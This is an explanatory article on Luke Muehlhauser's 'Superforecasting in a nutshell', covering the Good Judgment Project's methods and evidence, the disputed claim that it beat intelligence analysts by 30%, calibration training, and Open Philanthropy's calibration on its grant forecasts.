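# Luke Muehlhauser's "Superforecasting in a nutshell" and the research behind it

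## What does the post say, and what did its author correct?

Superforecasting uses human judgment to predict events. An organisation asks many people for probabilities, scores their forecasts as outcomes become known, identifies the people who are most accurate year after year, and combines their forecasts. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, developed the method with Barbara Mellers and a large team in a US government forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Luke Muehlhauser (2021) summarised it in three steps in *Superforecasting in a nutshell*, for readers who had never heard of it. He worked on forecasting and AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, and published the post on his personal website on 22 February 2021.

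The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the experimental research arm of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournament. It picked five teams from universities and industry and asked them about matters such as the price of Brent crude oil, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Zimbabwe, as members of one team recount in Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?* Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), a paper on the contest, reports that the project's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50/50 in 86.2% of all daily forecasts. Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and grouped them into elite teams.

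### Scoring a probability

A single probability forecast is hard to mark right or wrong. Someone who gives 90% to an event that doesn't happen may just have been unlucky. The tournament's official measure was the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Good Judgment Project adds the squared errors for both possibilities, so its scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong). A forecaster who puts 90% on an event also puts 10% on its not happening, so the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.5. Open Philanthropy counts only one of the two possibilities, which halves all these numbers.

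The scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected score is 2[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²], which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. Both exaggerating and hedging make the score worse on average.

A good Brier score requires two separate skills, calibration and resolution. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so about 20% of the events they give a 20% chance should occur. Resolution is the ability to give different probabilities to events that will happen and events that won't. Suppose 60 out of 200 events happen. One forecaster gives all 200 a 30% chance, and has perfect calibration, no resolution and an average score of 0.42. Another gives 90% to 50 events, of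 which 45 happen, and 10% to the other 150, of which 15 happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better average score, 0.18, and only these forecasts would help someone decide which events to prepare for.

### The three steps and the two results

Muehlhauser is writing about forecasting questions for which no giant dataset exists. Amazon can predict when a package will arrive by feeding data on past deliveries into a statistical model. Nobody can use that method to predict whether a novel product will succeed, whether China will invade Taiwan in the next decade, or whether there will be a global pandemic. In a footnote, he narrows the subject to "general-purpose" methods, meaning those that work on any reasonably well-specified question.

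Muehlhauser mentions one rival method, the prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. If a contract paying $1 trades at 60 cents, the price implies a probability of about 60%. He thought such markets promising but "mostly illegal in the US". The legal point is out of date. Kalshi, a large prediction-market platform, now advertises on American television. On 4 December 2026 the federal commodities regulator approved a 90-day process for reviewing contracts on subjects such as war and terrorism, which it can block, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). Courts have not settled whether state gambling laws also bind Kalshi. In November, Vladeck (2026) explained in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* that three federal appeals courts had split two to one and petitions were waiting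 at the Supreme Court.

The first step in Muehlhauser's account of the superforecasting method is to measure accuracy. He says hedge funds do this, but journalism, philanthropy, scientific research and the US intelligence community mostly don't, though he lists exceptions in a footnote, including his own employer. The next step is to pick out the forecasters who beat the rest by a wide margin several years in a row. He suggests the top 0.1%, which is much stricter than the project's 2%. Requiring several years of results guards against regression to the mean, because some of any year's best forecasters were lucky, and luck does not carry over to the next year. The last step is to ask these people the questions and use an aggregate of their answers.

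Muehlhauser admits that the usual method is "a bit more complicated than that". In a footnote, he adds that one might "team" the superforecasters in a certain way for higher accuracy, and he refers the reader to Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. He says nothing else about teams and nothing about training, although the project ran experiments on both. He doesn't mention AI either.

Muehlhauser then reports two results from the tournament, which by his count produced over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions and included several randomised controlled trials. The forecasts were very well calibrated: events given a 20% chance happened about 20% of the time, and those given an 80% chance about 80% of the time. They were also "far more accurate" than those of a typical forecaster or of the other approaches tried. The second result matters more, because a forecaster who says 30% to everything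 can be well calibrated if 30% of the events happen. Muehlhauser recognises this distinction in a footnote on long-range questions, where he offers a hunch that superforecasters could stay calibrated even with weak resolution.

He calls these results "pretty amazing" and is frustrated that the intelligence community, which paid for the research, had not taken them up. In his experience, very few people in US national security had heard of them. He gives the example of John Brennan, CIA director until 2017, who did not recognise Tetlock's project when the economist Tyler Cowen asked about it in an interview.

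Later research supports his claim of low uptake but suggests that the reasons are more complicated. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) draws on interviews with 25 national security professionals about two forecasting efforts: the tournament, and an internal prediction market that intelligence analysts had used on a classified network since 2010. The market used points instead of money and drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. One interviewee guessed that 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates had ever used its output, and its funding ran out in 2020. Nobody interviewed knew of any attempt to use tournament-style polls in a finished report. When asked what it would take to make such programmes permanent, 60% of interviewees gave answers that pointed to bureaucratic politics, 56% to decision-makers' lack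 of interest in numerical probabilities, and 48% to ignorance of how accurate the tools were. These percentages are a rough guide at best, because the interviewees already knew about the platforms and most came through the researchers' own contacts. Still, they suggest that telling more officials about superforecasting would not have been enough.

The post closes with advice. A body the size of the CIA or the Department of Defense employs enough people and makes enough forecasts to run the whole process itself, and should consider doing so, perhaps after a cheap trial with an outside firm. Smaller organisations can hire forecasters who already have a record. Muehlhauser names three suppliers:

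- Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, which sells the services of its superforecasters.
- Hypermind, whose "champion forecasters" have the best records over thousands of questions for corporate clients, in some cases going back almost two decades. Its usual aggregate includes other people's forecasts too, with much less weight.
- Metaculus, a forecasting platform that was then beginning to identify its most accurate users.

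Open Philanthropy had bought forecasts from all three. All three also accepted conditional questions, in which a client asks how likely an outcome is under each of two decisions the client could make. That comparison is usually the useful one for someone who has to choose.

### The 30% claim

On 7 March 2022, Muehlhauser edited the post's paragraph on accuracy to remove the claim that the method was 30% better than intelligence analysts, which he calls a "complicated issue" in footnote 5.

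The figure had been in circulation for more than eight years. It appeared on 1 November 2013 in *More Chatter Than Needed*, David Ignatius's Washington Post column arguing that the National Security Agency was collecting far more intercepted communications than good judgment required. Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. His source was an unnamed participant in the project, and he cited no study. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a different version from the project's side, in which the project beat a prediction market of professional analysts "by 25 or 30 percent". Ignatius's figure compares top individuals with the average analyst, while the project's compares two systems for combining forecasts.

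Only the comparison of systems was tested in a study. In a paper that was never published, Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, and three colleagues compared forecasts on 139 questions that had run both in the tournament and on the analysts' internal market between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The analysts' market had an average Brier score of 0.23 and the Good Judgment Project's best method scored 0.15, an improvement of 34.7%. The percentage is the reduction in squared error, so it does not mean that the forecasters got a third more questions right.

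The winning method was called All Surveys Logit. It took the latest forecasts from selected people who had entered their probabilities directly, rather than by trading, and gave more weight to those with better records, more expertise and more promising psychological profiles. It then moved the combined forecast closer to 0 or 1, a step called extremizing, to compensate for each forecaster having only part of the group's information.

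Arb Research, a new consultancy working with funding from Open Philanthropy, challenged the popular version of the claim on 6 March 2022, the day before Muehlhauser's edit. Muehlhauser had commented on the work. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022, listed by forum username) reviewed every study the team could find that compared skilled forecasters with experts. The team had almost no doubt that such forecasters beat the general public, and little doubt that they beat simple statistical models. The evidence on experts was thin, and the team thought most people had misread the best-known piece of it.

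Their main objection was that Goldstein had compared two ways of combining opinions as much as two groups of people. The analysts used a prediction market, apparently with little trading, and prices in such a market are slow to reflect what its members know. The Good Judgment Project used a polished algorithm to combine its forecasters' answers. With that algorithm, the project's forecasters did a third better than the analysts. More or less the same pool of forecasters did about as well as the analysts when they used an ordinary prediction market, and notably worse when their answers were simply averaged. Nobody tried the algorithm on the analysts' forecasts. Misha Yagudin, one of the reviewers, expected that it would have narrowed the gap.

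Two other objections carry less weight. Goldstein's team chose All Surveys Logit from about twenty candidates after seeing the results, which tends to make the chosen method look better than it is, but they answered that several other methods came within 2% of it. Forecasters could also gain slightly by leaning towards yes, because each question's score was averaged over the days it stayed open, and a question of the form "will this happen by June?" closes early if the event occurs. The project rewarded the people in its polls on this measure, while the traders in both markets worked under a different rule.

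Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a paper on forecasting for government, added in the comments that the analysts' market may not have measured expertise. Analysts specialise, but they chose which questions to answer, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the rouble as a break from work.

The reviewers' own text also repeated part of the misconception at first, saying that superforecasters had outperformed the intelligence community. A commenter, Tim Oliver, pointed out that the winning pool held thousands of regular forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Yagudin replied with a 2017 paper by Mellers, Tetlock and other project members, which cited Goldstein's study as showing that superforecasters had beaten analysts by roughly 30%. Oliver said the paper was wrong. Arb wrote to Good Judgment Inc. and learned by 14 March that the study contained no pool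 made up only of superforecasters. The reviewers changed their wording to credit "the Good Judgment Project's best-performing aggregation method".

Soon afterwards, two Good Judgment executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, gave the company's full reply. They conceded that imprecise language on its website had added to the confusion. They had no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. They also couldn't compare a superforecasters' market with the analysts' market directly, because the superforecasters had no market of their own until the tournament's fourth year, after Goldstein collected his data. Instead, they combined two results. In the third year, All Surveys Logit had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7%. In the fourth, the company's chief data scientist found no statistically significant difference between All Surveys Logit and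 the superforecasters' market on the same questions. The argument is fair but loose, because the results come from different years and different questions, and failing to detect a difference is weaker than showing that two methods are equally good. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler themselves called it only the closest they could come.

They could not explain Ignatius's number either. When his column appeared, fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's 139 questions had closed, so the number cannot have come from the finished study. Ruhl says someone leaked early results to Ignatius. Good Judgment wondered whether he had seen figures from the previous year. Outsiders have little chance of checking, because much of the information about the analysts' market is classified and Good Judgment does not know which 139 of the study year's 161 tournament questions the comparison used.

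By the end, the two sides agreed that the project's best algorithm for combining forecasts, applied to a mixed crowd, beat the analysts' market by about a third, and that nobody had tested superforecasters alone against analysts on equal terms. They still disagreed about how much of the lead came from the algorithm. Yagudin thought it was "likely partly" responsible. Oliver replied that nobody had separated its effect from other possible causes, such as the $150 gift cards that the project's forecasters received for a year's work, or a tendency among analysts to trust information too much because it is secret. A year later, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, who run Arb, wrote in IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) that a fair comparison gave the amateurs a 10% advantage, which was not statistically significant.

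Broader comparisons of forecasters and experts also look close. Leech and Yagudin describe a Hypermind project with 217 questions on infectious disease, in which experienced forecasters did 3% better than the average expert and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. Arb also went back to Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* and found that the "dilettantes" in its main experiment were people with doctorates forecasting outside their own area, though many people remember the book as showing that well-informed amateurs match experts.

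Muehlhauser missed one sentence when he edited the post. In his advice to small organisations, he still recommends hiring "the superforecasters who out-predicted intelligence community analysts" in the tournament through Good Judgment Inc., but the company says it has no data for that comparison.

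## What made the Good Judgment Project's forecasts accurate?

The Good Judgment Project chose at random which forecasters to train and which to put in teams, so that it could measure the effects. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) credit the project's win to five things: spotting talent, training people in probability, putting them in teams, putting the best of them in elite teams, and combining forecasts with new algorithms. Muehlhauser's three steps cover the first and last of these.

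### The experiment

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years. The project started with 2,246 volunteers, nearly all graduates, and scored them on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could change their forecasts as often as they liked. Pay didn't depend on accuracy, but leaderboards showed everyone how they were doing.

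In the first year, the project randomly assigned each volunteer to probability training, training in imagining scenarios, or no training. It also randomly assigned them to work alone, work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, join an online team of up to 25, or trade in a prediction market. The 2014 paper leaves out the prediction market's results. In the second year, the project dropped scenario training and the group that worked alone but saw other people's forecasts, cut the teams to 15 at most, and added the elite teams.

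### Training

The probability training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start by asking how often the event had happened in a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. It also covered averaging estimates from polls, models and expert panels, extending existing trends when forecasting a quantity, and watching for common errors such as overconfidence and looking only for evidence that supports one's view.

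In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) illustrate the reference class with the American claim in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. By their count, about 13% of the world's countries had such weapons, as did about 17% of those in the Middle East. Both figures are far below the near certainty that policymakers took from the intelligence reports, though neither settles whether Iraq had the weapons. The researchers found no record that the intelligence analysts had considered a base rate.

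Training improved accuracy in every year of the tournament. Chang and colleagues compared trained and untrained people who worked alone, and report that training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%, although their table gives 12% for the second year. The improvement is small, but substantial for less than an hour of training, and it lasted through forecasting seasons of eight to ten months.

Nobody knows which parts of the training improved accuracy. By the fourth year, the training covered ten principles, some about probability and some about politics. When explaining a forecast, trained forecasters could tick the principles they had used. Using comparison classes was the only principle with a statistically significant link to better accuracy, and the political principles showed no benefit. This is weak evidence, because people chose when to use each principle and may have chosen comparison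 classes for questions where good ones were easy to find.

### Teams

Teams had a larger effect than training. In the first year, people who could see others' forecasts were more accurate than people working alone, and people in teams were more accurate still. Team members shared news articles, explained their reasoning and encouraged each other. Those who commented more tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was modest (about 0.2). Teams also got extra instruction in how to criticise constructively and hold each other to high standards of evidence, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of working together from the effect of that instruction.

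The result surprised some psychologists, since a large literature describes groups that suppress dissent and reinforce each other's errors. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) suspect that these teams avoided these problems because their members were strangers who met only online, had no purpose except accuracy, and never had to agree on a forecast.

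The next table gives average Brier scores for individual forecasters in the second year, on questions open for at least a month. Lower scores are better.

| Forecasters in year 2 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
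| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Everyone improved as the deadline approached and the outcome became clearer. The benefits of training and teams overlapped, since trained and untrained teams had the same score in a question's last week. In the first week, the superforecasters were about as accurate as untrained people working alone were in the last.

### The elite teams

The project formed its elite teams by taking the five best performers from each of the first year's twelve experimental groups and dividing these 60 into five teams of 12. They worked much harder than everyone else, answering 95 questions on average, compared with 61 for members of ordinary teams, and making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with about 1.5 for other forecasters. They also shared more news and asked each other more questions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*.

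The scores in the table can't show how much of the superforecasters' lead came from talent, effort or excellent teammates, because the project put its top performers into elite teams and kept no comparison group of equally good people working alone.

Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, compared forecasters who had just made the cutoff for an elite team with those who had just missed it. The two groups had almost the same records, so which side of the cutoff a person fell on was close to chance. An invitation to an elite team raised a person's accuracy in the following year by about 0.27 standard deviations. Talent can't explain that gain, but the gain reflects everything that came with the invitation, including the title, the training and any extra effort the honour inspired. Some of those who just missed the cutoff were working alone, so part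 of the gain may come from joining any team, elite or not.

The best forecasters also seem to keep their lead without a team. In the tournament's fourth year, 122 of them traded individually in a prediction market, most of whom had earned their place as traders. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues found in *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) that this market scored 0.173, against 0.215 for a market of 404 ordinary traders (lower is better). The elite teams' combined forecasts scored 0.156 that year, which was not significantly better than the elite market. Top forecasters were not randomly assigned to teams or the market, so the similarity of those two scores is only suggestive. But the elite market's lead over ordinary traders is good support for Muehlhauser's choice to make selection the core of the method and mention teams only in a footnote.

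Project members concluded in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". That seems right, though the proportions are still unknown.

### Traits and habits

Before the tournament, everyone took about two hours of psychological and political tests. The more accurate forecasters knew more about politics and scored higher on tests of intelligence and numeracy. They also enjoyed hard puzzles and tended to think of forecasting as a skill that takes practice. The 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues adds actively open-minded thinking, which means looking for evidence against one's own beliefs and taking it seriously.

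The evidence that open-mindedness predicts accuracy is weaker than the evidence for cognitive ability. When Chang and colleagues included several traits in one statistical model, cognitive ability predicted accuracy in all four years and open-mindedness in none. Their full model, which also included training and the number of updates, explained only 10 to 20% of the differences in accuracy between people. An organisation could use tests of these traits to decide whom to try out, but the tests are a poor substitute for a track record.

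Frequent updating was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy. This is partly because the tournament scored each forecast on every day a question was open and carried the old number forward until the forecaster changed it, so ignoring the news kept hurting a forecaster's score. Updating may also be a sign of interest in the question. Training and teams still improved accuracy after Mellers and colleagues controlled for when and how often people forecast.

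The best forecasters' fine distinctions carried real information too. When researchers rounded the superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 10%, their scores got significantly worse.

### Luck and the cutoff

Selecting Muehlhauser's top 0.1% would have left the project with two people from a pool of 2,246 volunteers. Atanasov and colleagues recommend at least five to ten forecasters for each question, which would require a pool of 5,000 to 10,000 at 0.1%. They don't regard the project's 2% cutoff as a fixed rule, and they expect that relaxing it to 5% would reduce accuracy only slightly.

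Muehlhauser also wants people who stay on top "without regression to the mean". The superforecasters did this as a group, staying accurate for two years after their selection, but individuals were less consistent. Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It* repeats a figure from Tetlock's book that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If the rankings were pure luck, only about 2% would stay in the top 2%, so 70% is strong evidence of skill, but it still falls short of the consistency that Muehlhauser's wording suggests.

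Ordinary forecasters regressed substantially toward the mean. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.38 for people who gave probabilities directly and 0.20 for market traders. At 0.38, someone at the 90th percentile one year would on average be near the 65th the next. The superforecasters probably avoided this partly because the project moved them to elite teams, which helped offset the expected loss of some of their earlier luck. An organisation that only selects last year's best forecasters, without changing how they work, should expect some of them to do worse the next year.

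### Combining the forecasts

The project's most successful algorithm converted each forecast to log odds, took a weighted average, extremized the average by multiplying it by a number usually greater than 1, and converted the result back to a probability. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

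Suppose three people with equal weight say 60%, 70% and 80%:

- Their log odds are 0.405, 0.847 and 1.386.
- The average is 0.880, which converts back to about 71%.
- With an illustrative multiplier of 2, the log odds become 1.759, or about 85%.

A group's combined forecast can justifiably be more confident than any member's. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent clue that justifies moving to 70%. Someone who knew all three clues would multiply the odds together, (7/3)³, and arrive at about 93%. The average of the three forecasts is still 70%, because each person knows only one clue. If all three had found the same clue, 70% would be correct and extremizing would be a mistake. In this example, the right multiplier is 3 when the clues are independent and 1 when they are identical.

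Real groups are somewhere in between, so the project estimated the multiplier from earlier years' results. For the fourth year it used 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for elite teams. The elite teams' multiplier may have been lower because their members had already shared more of what they knew.

For ordinary teams in the fourth year, the algorithm used only the most recent 20% of forecasts on a question and gave the person with the most accurate track record about 16 times as much weight as the median person.

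The aggregation method mattered less than the choice of forecasters. In the fourth year, a simple average of the ordinary teams' forecasts scored 0.228, and the full algorithm improved that to 0.203. A simple average of the elite teams' forecasts scored 0.166, and the full algorithm improved that to 0.156. Averaging probabilities instead of log odds made almost no difference once the other steps were in place. Simple averages from just two of the ten elite teams, 24 to 28 people, still scored about 0.176. A small organisation with a few proven forecasters could therefore use a simple average and lose little accuracy.

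### How good was the calibration?

Individual forecasters came close to the calibration Muehlhauser reports but were slightly overconfident. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts from three years of the tournament, leaving out the superforecasters. They compared how confident people were in the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome occurred. On average, people were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time. Earlier studies, mostly in laboratories, had typically found a gap of about 9 percentage points.

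Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 points, compared with 0.7 points for trained people in teams. Training mainly lowered people's confidence, while teamwork mainly made them right more often. People in their third year were no better calibrated than people in their first.

Calibration was worst at complete certainty. When people said 100%, they were right 84% of the time, less often than when they said 95%, when they were right 90% of the time. Many of the failures were old forecasts that nobody had revised. In the first two years, according to Mellers and colleagues, forecasts of 100% made early in the period a question was open were right about 70% of the time, and those made near the end about 90%. Superforecasters were better calibrated than trained people in ordinary teams, but they were also a little overconfident.

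Muehlhauser was describing the output of the whole method, though, which combines individual forecasts. Averaging tends to produce forecasts that are too cautious, even though individuals tend to be too confident, and extremizing corrects this excess caution. After that correction, the elite teams' forecasts in the fourth year had a calibration error of 0.009 on the Brier scale. If every question had been yes-or-no, this would mean a typical gap of about 7 percentage points between the stated probability and how often the event happened. That is good calibration, but less precise than Muehlhauser's summary suggests. Ordinary teams did just as well on this measure, at 0.008, so the elite teams' whole advantage came from resolution.

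Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will sometimes look foolish. On 1 September 2011, the tournament opened a question on whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. (Muehlhauser's example of a tournament question is similar, about a deadly incident in the South China Sea in 2013.) The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the share of past four-month periods with such an event, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman caught fishing illegally in South Korean waters stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death.

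The trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. Someone who said 15% throughout would also have scored 1.44. The trained teams probably did worse because they followed their training, starting from the base rate and adjusting as time ran out.

The outcome of one question can't show that 20% was the wrong starting estimate. If events like this happen one time in five, a forecaster who always says 20% will score 0.08 on four questions out of five and 1.28 on the other, for an average of 0.32. Someone who always says 50% will score 0.5 on every question, which is never as bad as 1.28 but is worse on average.

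## How did Open Philanthropy use this research in its own decisions?

Open Philanthropy had reason to care about forecasting because its grants are bets on uncertain outcomes. *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (Muehlhauser, 2016) gives two examples of its estimates: a 20% chance that a particular criminal justice campaign would succeed, and a 10% chance that a certain kind of advanced AI would arrive within 20 years.

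Badly calibrated probabilities can lead a funder to choose the wrong grant. Suppose two grants cost the same. One has a 20% chance of doing 10 units of good, so it is worth 2 units on average. Staff give the other a 90% chance of doing 3 units, which makes it worth 2.7, so the funder chooses it. If the things staff call 90% likely happen only 60% of the time, the second grant is actually worth 1.8, less than the first.

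Muehlhauser gave further reasons in an internal document that Open Philanthropy later quoted. A colleague who writes that success "seems likely" could mean 55% or 90%. People also forget what they expected of a grantee unless they wrote it down. A funder that can't measure how much good it did can at least check whether its predictions came true.

### Advice from Tetlock and the literature

In March 2016, Muehlhauser and two colleagues asked Tetlock how to forecast better. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Philip Tetlock, March 8, 2016* (2016), he suggested that staff practise on questions that would close within six months, some within one month. For distant goals, they could forecast a cluster of nearer-term events that would show whether the world was on the expected path. He thought combining colleagues' judgments was especially valuable, and that few organisations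 did it. He also proposed hiring an outside generalist as a benchmark, because if Open Philanthropy's specialists couldn't beat that person in their own fields, they had a lot of room to improve. In his experience of workshops with other organisations, though, the insiders usually forecast better than the outsiders.

Muehlhauser's survey that October listed eight pieces of advice with some academic support. They included training in probability (he found the Good Judgment Project's experiment "especially compelling"), rewarding accuracy, looking for reasons one might be wrong, splitting a problem into parts and combining several people's judgments. He also advised learning a lot about the subject, a point he included so that readers wouldn't overestimate how much forecasting skill carries over between fields. The list is more a set of leads than a review of the evidence, because he had only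 skimmed the studies and suspected that some would look "deeply flawed" on closer reading.

### Calibration training

The survey's most concrete proposal was calibration training, in which people answer factual questions, say how confident they are, and then see the correct answers. After enough questions, someone might notice that they are right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure, and start saying 65% instead.

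Muehlhauser attended a webinar by Hubbard Decision Research, a company that sells calibration training. The two other participants began "grossly overconfident" and were perfectly calibrated on the last set of questions. The company's founder, Doug Hubbard, reported similar results for more than 1,000 people. *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* quotes him as saying that 80% were ideally calibrated after the fifth exercise, another 10% improved significantly, and 10% didn't improve. These figures come from the company that sells the training, and they are based on trivia questions.

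Hubbard's evidence on real forecasts comes from a 1997 test. He trained 16 analysts at Giga, an IT research firm, then asked them and 16 of the firm's untrained clients for the same 20 predictions about the industry. The analysts were well calibrated and the clients very overconfident. Muehlhauser pointed out that nobody had assigned the training at random, and professional analysts may well differ from their customers in other ways.

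Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested Hubbard's course independently in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, and got a less favorable result. They asked 70 Canadian intelligence analysts about city populations before and after the course. When the analysts had to give a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer, they started out overconfident and improved a lot. On true-or-false questions they started out underconfident, and the training made them more so. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mostly lowered people's confidence, which helps only those who are overconfident. They had no untrained comparison group, but it is hard to explain improvement on one task and decline on the other as a general gain in self-knowledge.

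Some evidence suggests that training on one subject can help with another. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2024) ran a college football forecasting tournament with 153 business students and found that less than half an hour of generic training modestly improved calibration and Brier scores. They call this a proof of concept. Tetlock also expects only modest transfer, and in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he advises philanthropists to practise on projects much like the ones they fund.

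Open Philanthropy went ahead with trivia-based training. In mid-2016 it hired Spark Wave to build a training app, Calibrate Your Judgment, which it released free to the public in December 2018. Muehlhauser (2018) recounts in *Reflections on the Development of "Calibrate Your Judgment"* that the job was harder than expected. Automatically generated maths problems bored people, so Open Philanthropy licensed thousands of trivia questions, but most were too easy or too hard to teach much. He thought a better app might include questions about future events.

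Muehlhauser had warned in the survey that calibration isn't enough without resolution. He found it plausible that calibration training mainly improves calibration, while knowledge of the subject improves resolution. One experiment he cites taught people to tell European from American handwriting by showing them samples of each. They then classified 71% of new samples correctly, compared with 51% for people who hadn't seen the samples. He considered the evidence for this distinction thin, but Open Philanthropy's own forecasts later fitted it well.

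### Putting probabilities on grants

By 2016, Open Philanthropy staff had begun attaching forecasts to grants. The internal document that recommends a grant has an optional table where the staff member responsible for the grant, called the investigator, writes a prediction, a probability and a date. One investigator gave a 70% chance that by January 2018 a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK. Another gave a 20% chance that by July 2022 researchers would run a COVID-19 vaccine trial that deliberately infected volunteers.

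The investigator later marks each prediction true, false or "not assessed", usually when the grant comes up for renewal. Staff can see their own calibration on a dashboard.

Prieto (2022) published the results in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* By 16 March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 were ready to score, and investigators had marked 743 as true or false. The mean Brier score was 0.217 on a scale from 0 to 1. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

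This table groups the 743 predictions by stated probability. Each row includes its upper limit but not its lower one, so a forecast of exactly 90% is in the 80–90% row.

| Stated probability | Predictions | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
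| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

### Good calibration, low resolution

A Brier score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Variability depends only on the share of predicted events that happen. If that share is b, variability is b(1 − b). Here 382 of the 743 predictions came true, or 51.4%, so variability is 0.514 × 0.486, or about 0.250. Someone who gave every event a 51.4% chance would get that score.

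Resolution measures how far the share of predictions that came true in each row of the table is from the overall 51%. It is the squared difference, averaged over all the predictions. The 44 predictions in the lowest row came true 11% of the time, about 40 points below average, so each contributes 0.16. The 151 predictions in the 40–50% row came true 46% of the time, so each contributes only 0.003. The average is 0.037, out of a possible 0.25.

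The remaining term is the calibration error, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. In his workshop slides *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), Prieto gives the full sum as 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217. A calibration error of 0.004 means a typical gap of about 6 percentage points.

On Open Philanthropy's scale, the Good Judgment Project's elite teams had a calibration error of about 0.0045 in the tournament's fourth year. Open Philanthropy's grantmakers were therefore roughly as well calibrated as the superforecasters' combined forecasts. The elite teams' overall score, about 0.08 on the same scale, was far better than the grantmakers'. The comparison is loose because the two groups answered different questions and the tournament's forecasters could keep updating their forecasts.

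Muehlhauser's explanation is that people can become well calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but good resolution requires researching each question. Staff spent seconds or minutes on most of their forecasts. Prieto was unsure whether spending more time would be worthwhile, since calibrated probabilities are already useful and investigators have other work.

The choice of questions may also have kept resolution low. A commenter on the forum copy of the report suggested that staff were picking the questions they felt least sure about, and Prieto agreed that this was possible. Research can't add much resolution on questions that really are close to coin flips. We can't use the data to separate the two explanations, or to show that the training app produced the good calibration. Accuracy didn't seem to improve over time, although improvement was one of Muehlhauser's reasons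 for making forecasts.

### How far to trust the results

Staff were most clearly miscalibrated at the top of the scale. Of the eight predictions they considered more than 90% likely, five (63%) came true. If each had independently had a 95% chance, the probability of three or more failures would have been less than 1 in 100. Staff were therefore probably overconfident here, but eight predictions are too few to tell by how much. The method Prieto used for error bars gives a range of roughly 35% to 83% for the true rate.

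Elsewhere, the results showed milder signs of overconfidence. After a reader pointed out that several rows were off in the same direction, Prieto fitted a straight line to the results. The 95% confidence interval for its slope ran from 0.77 to just under 1, where 1 would mean no general overconfidence.

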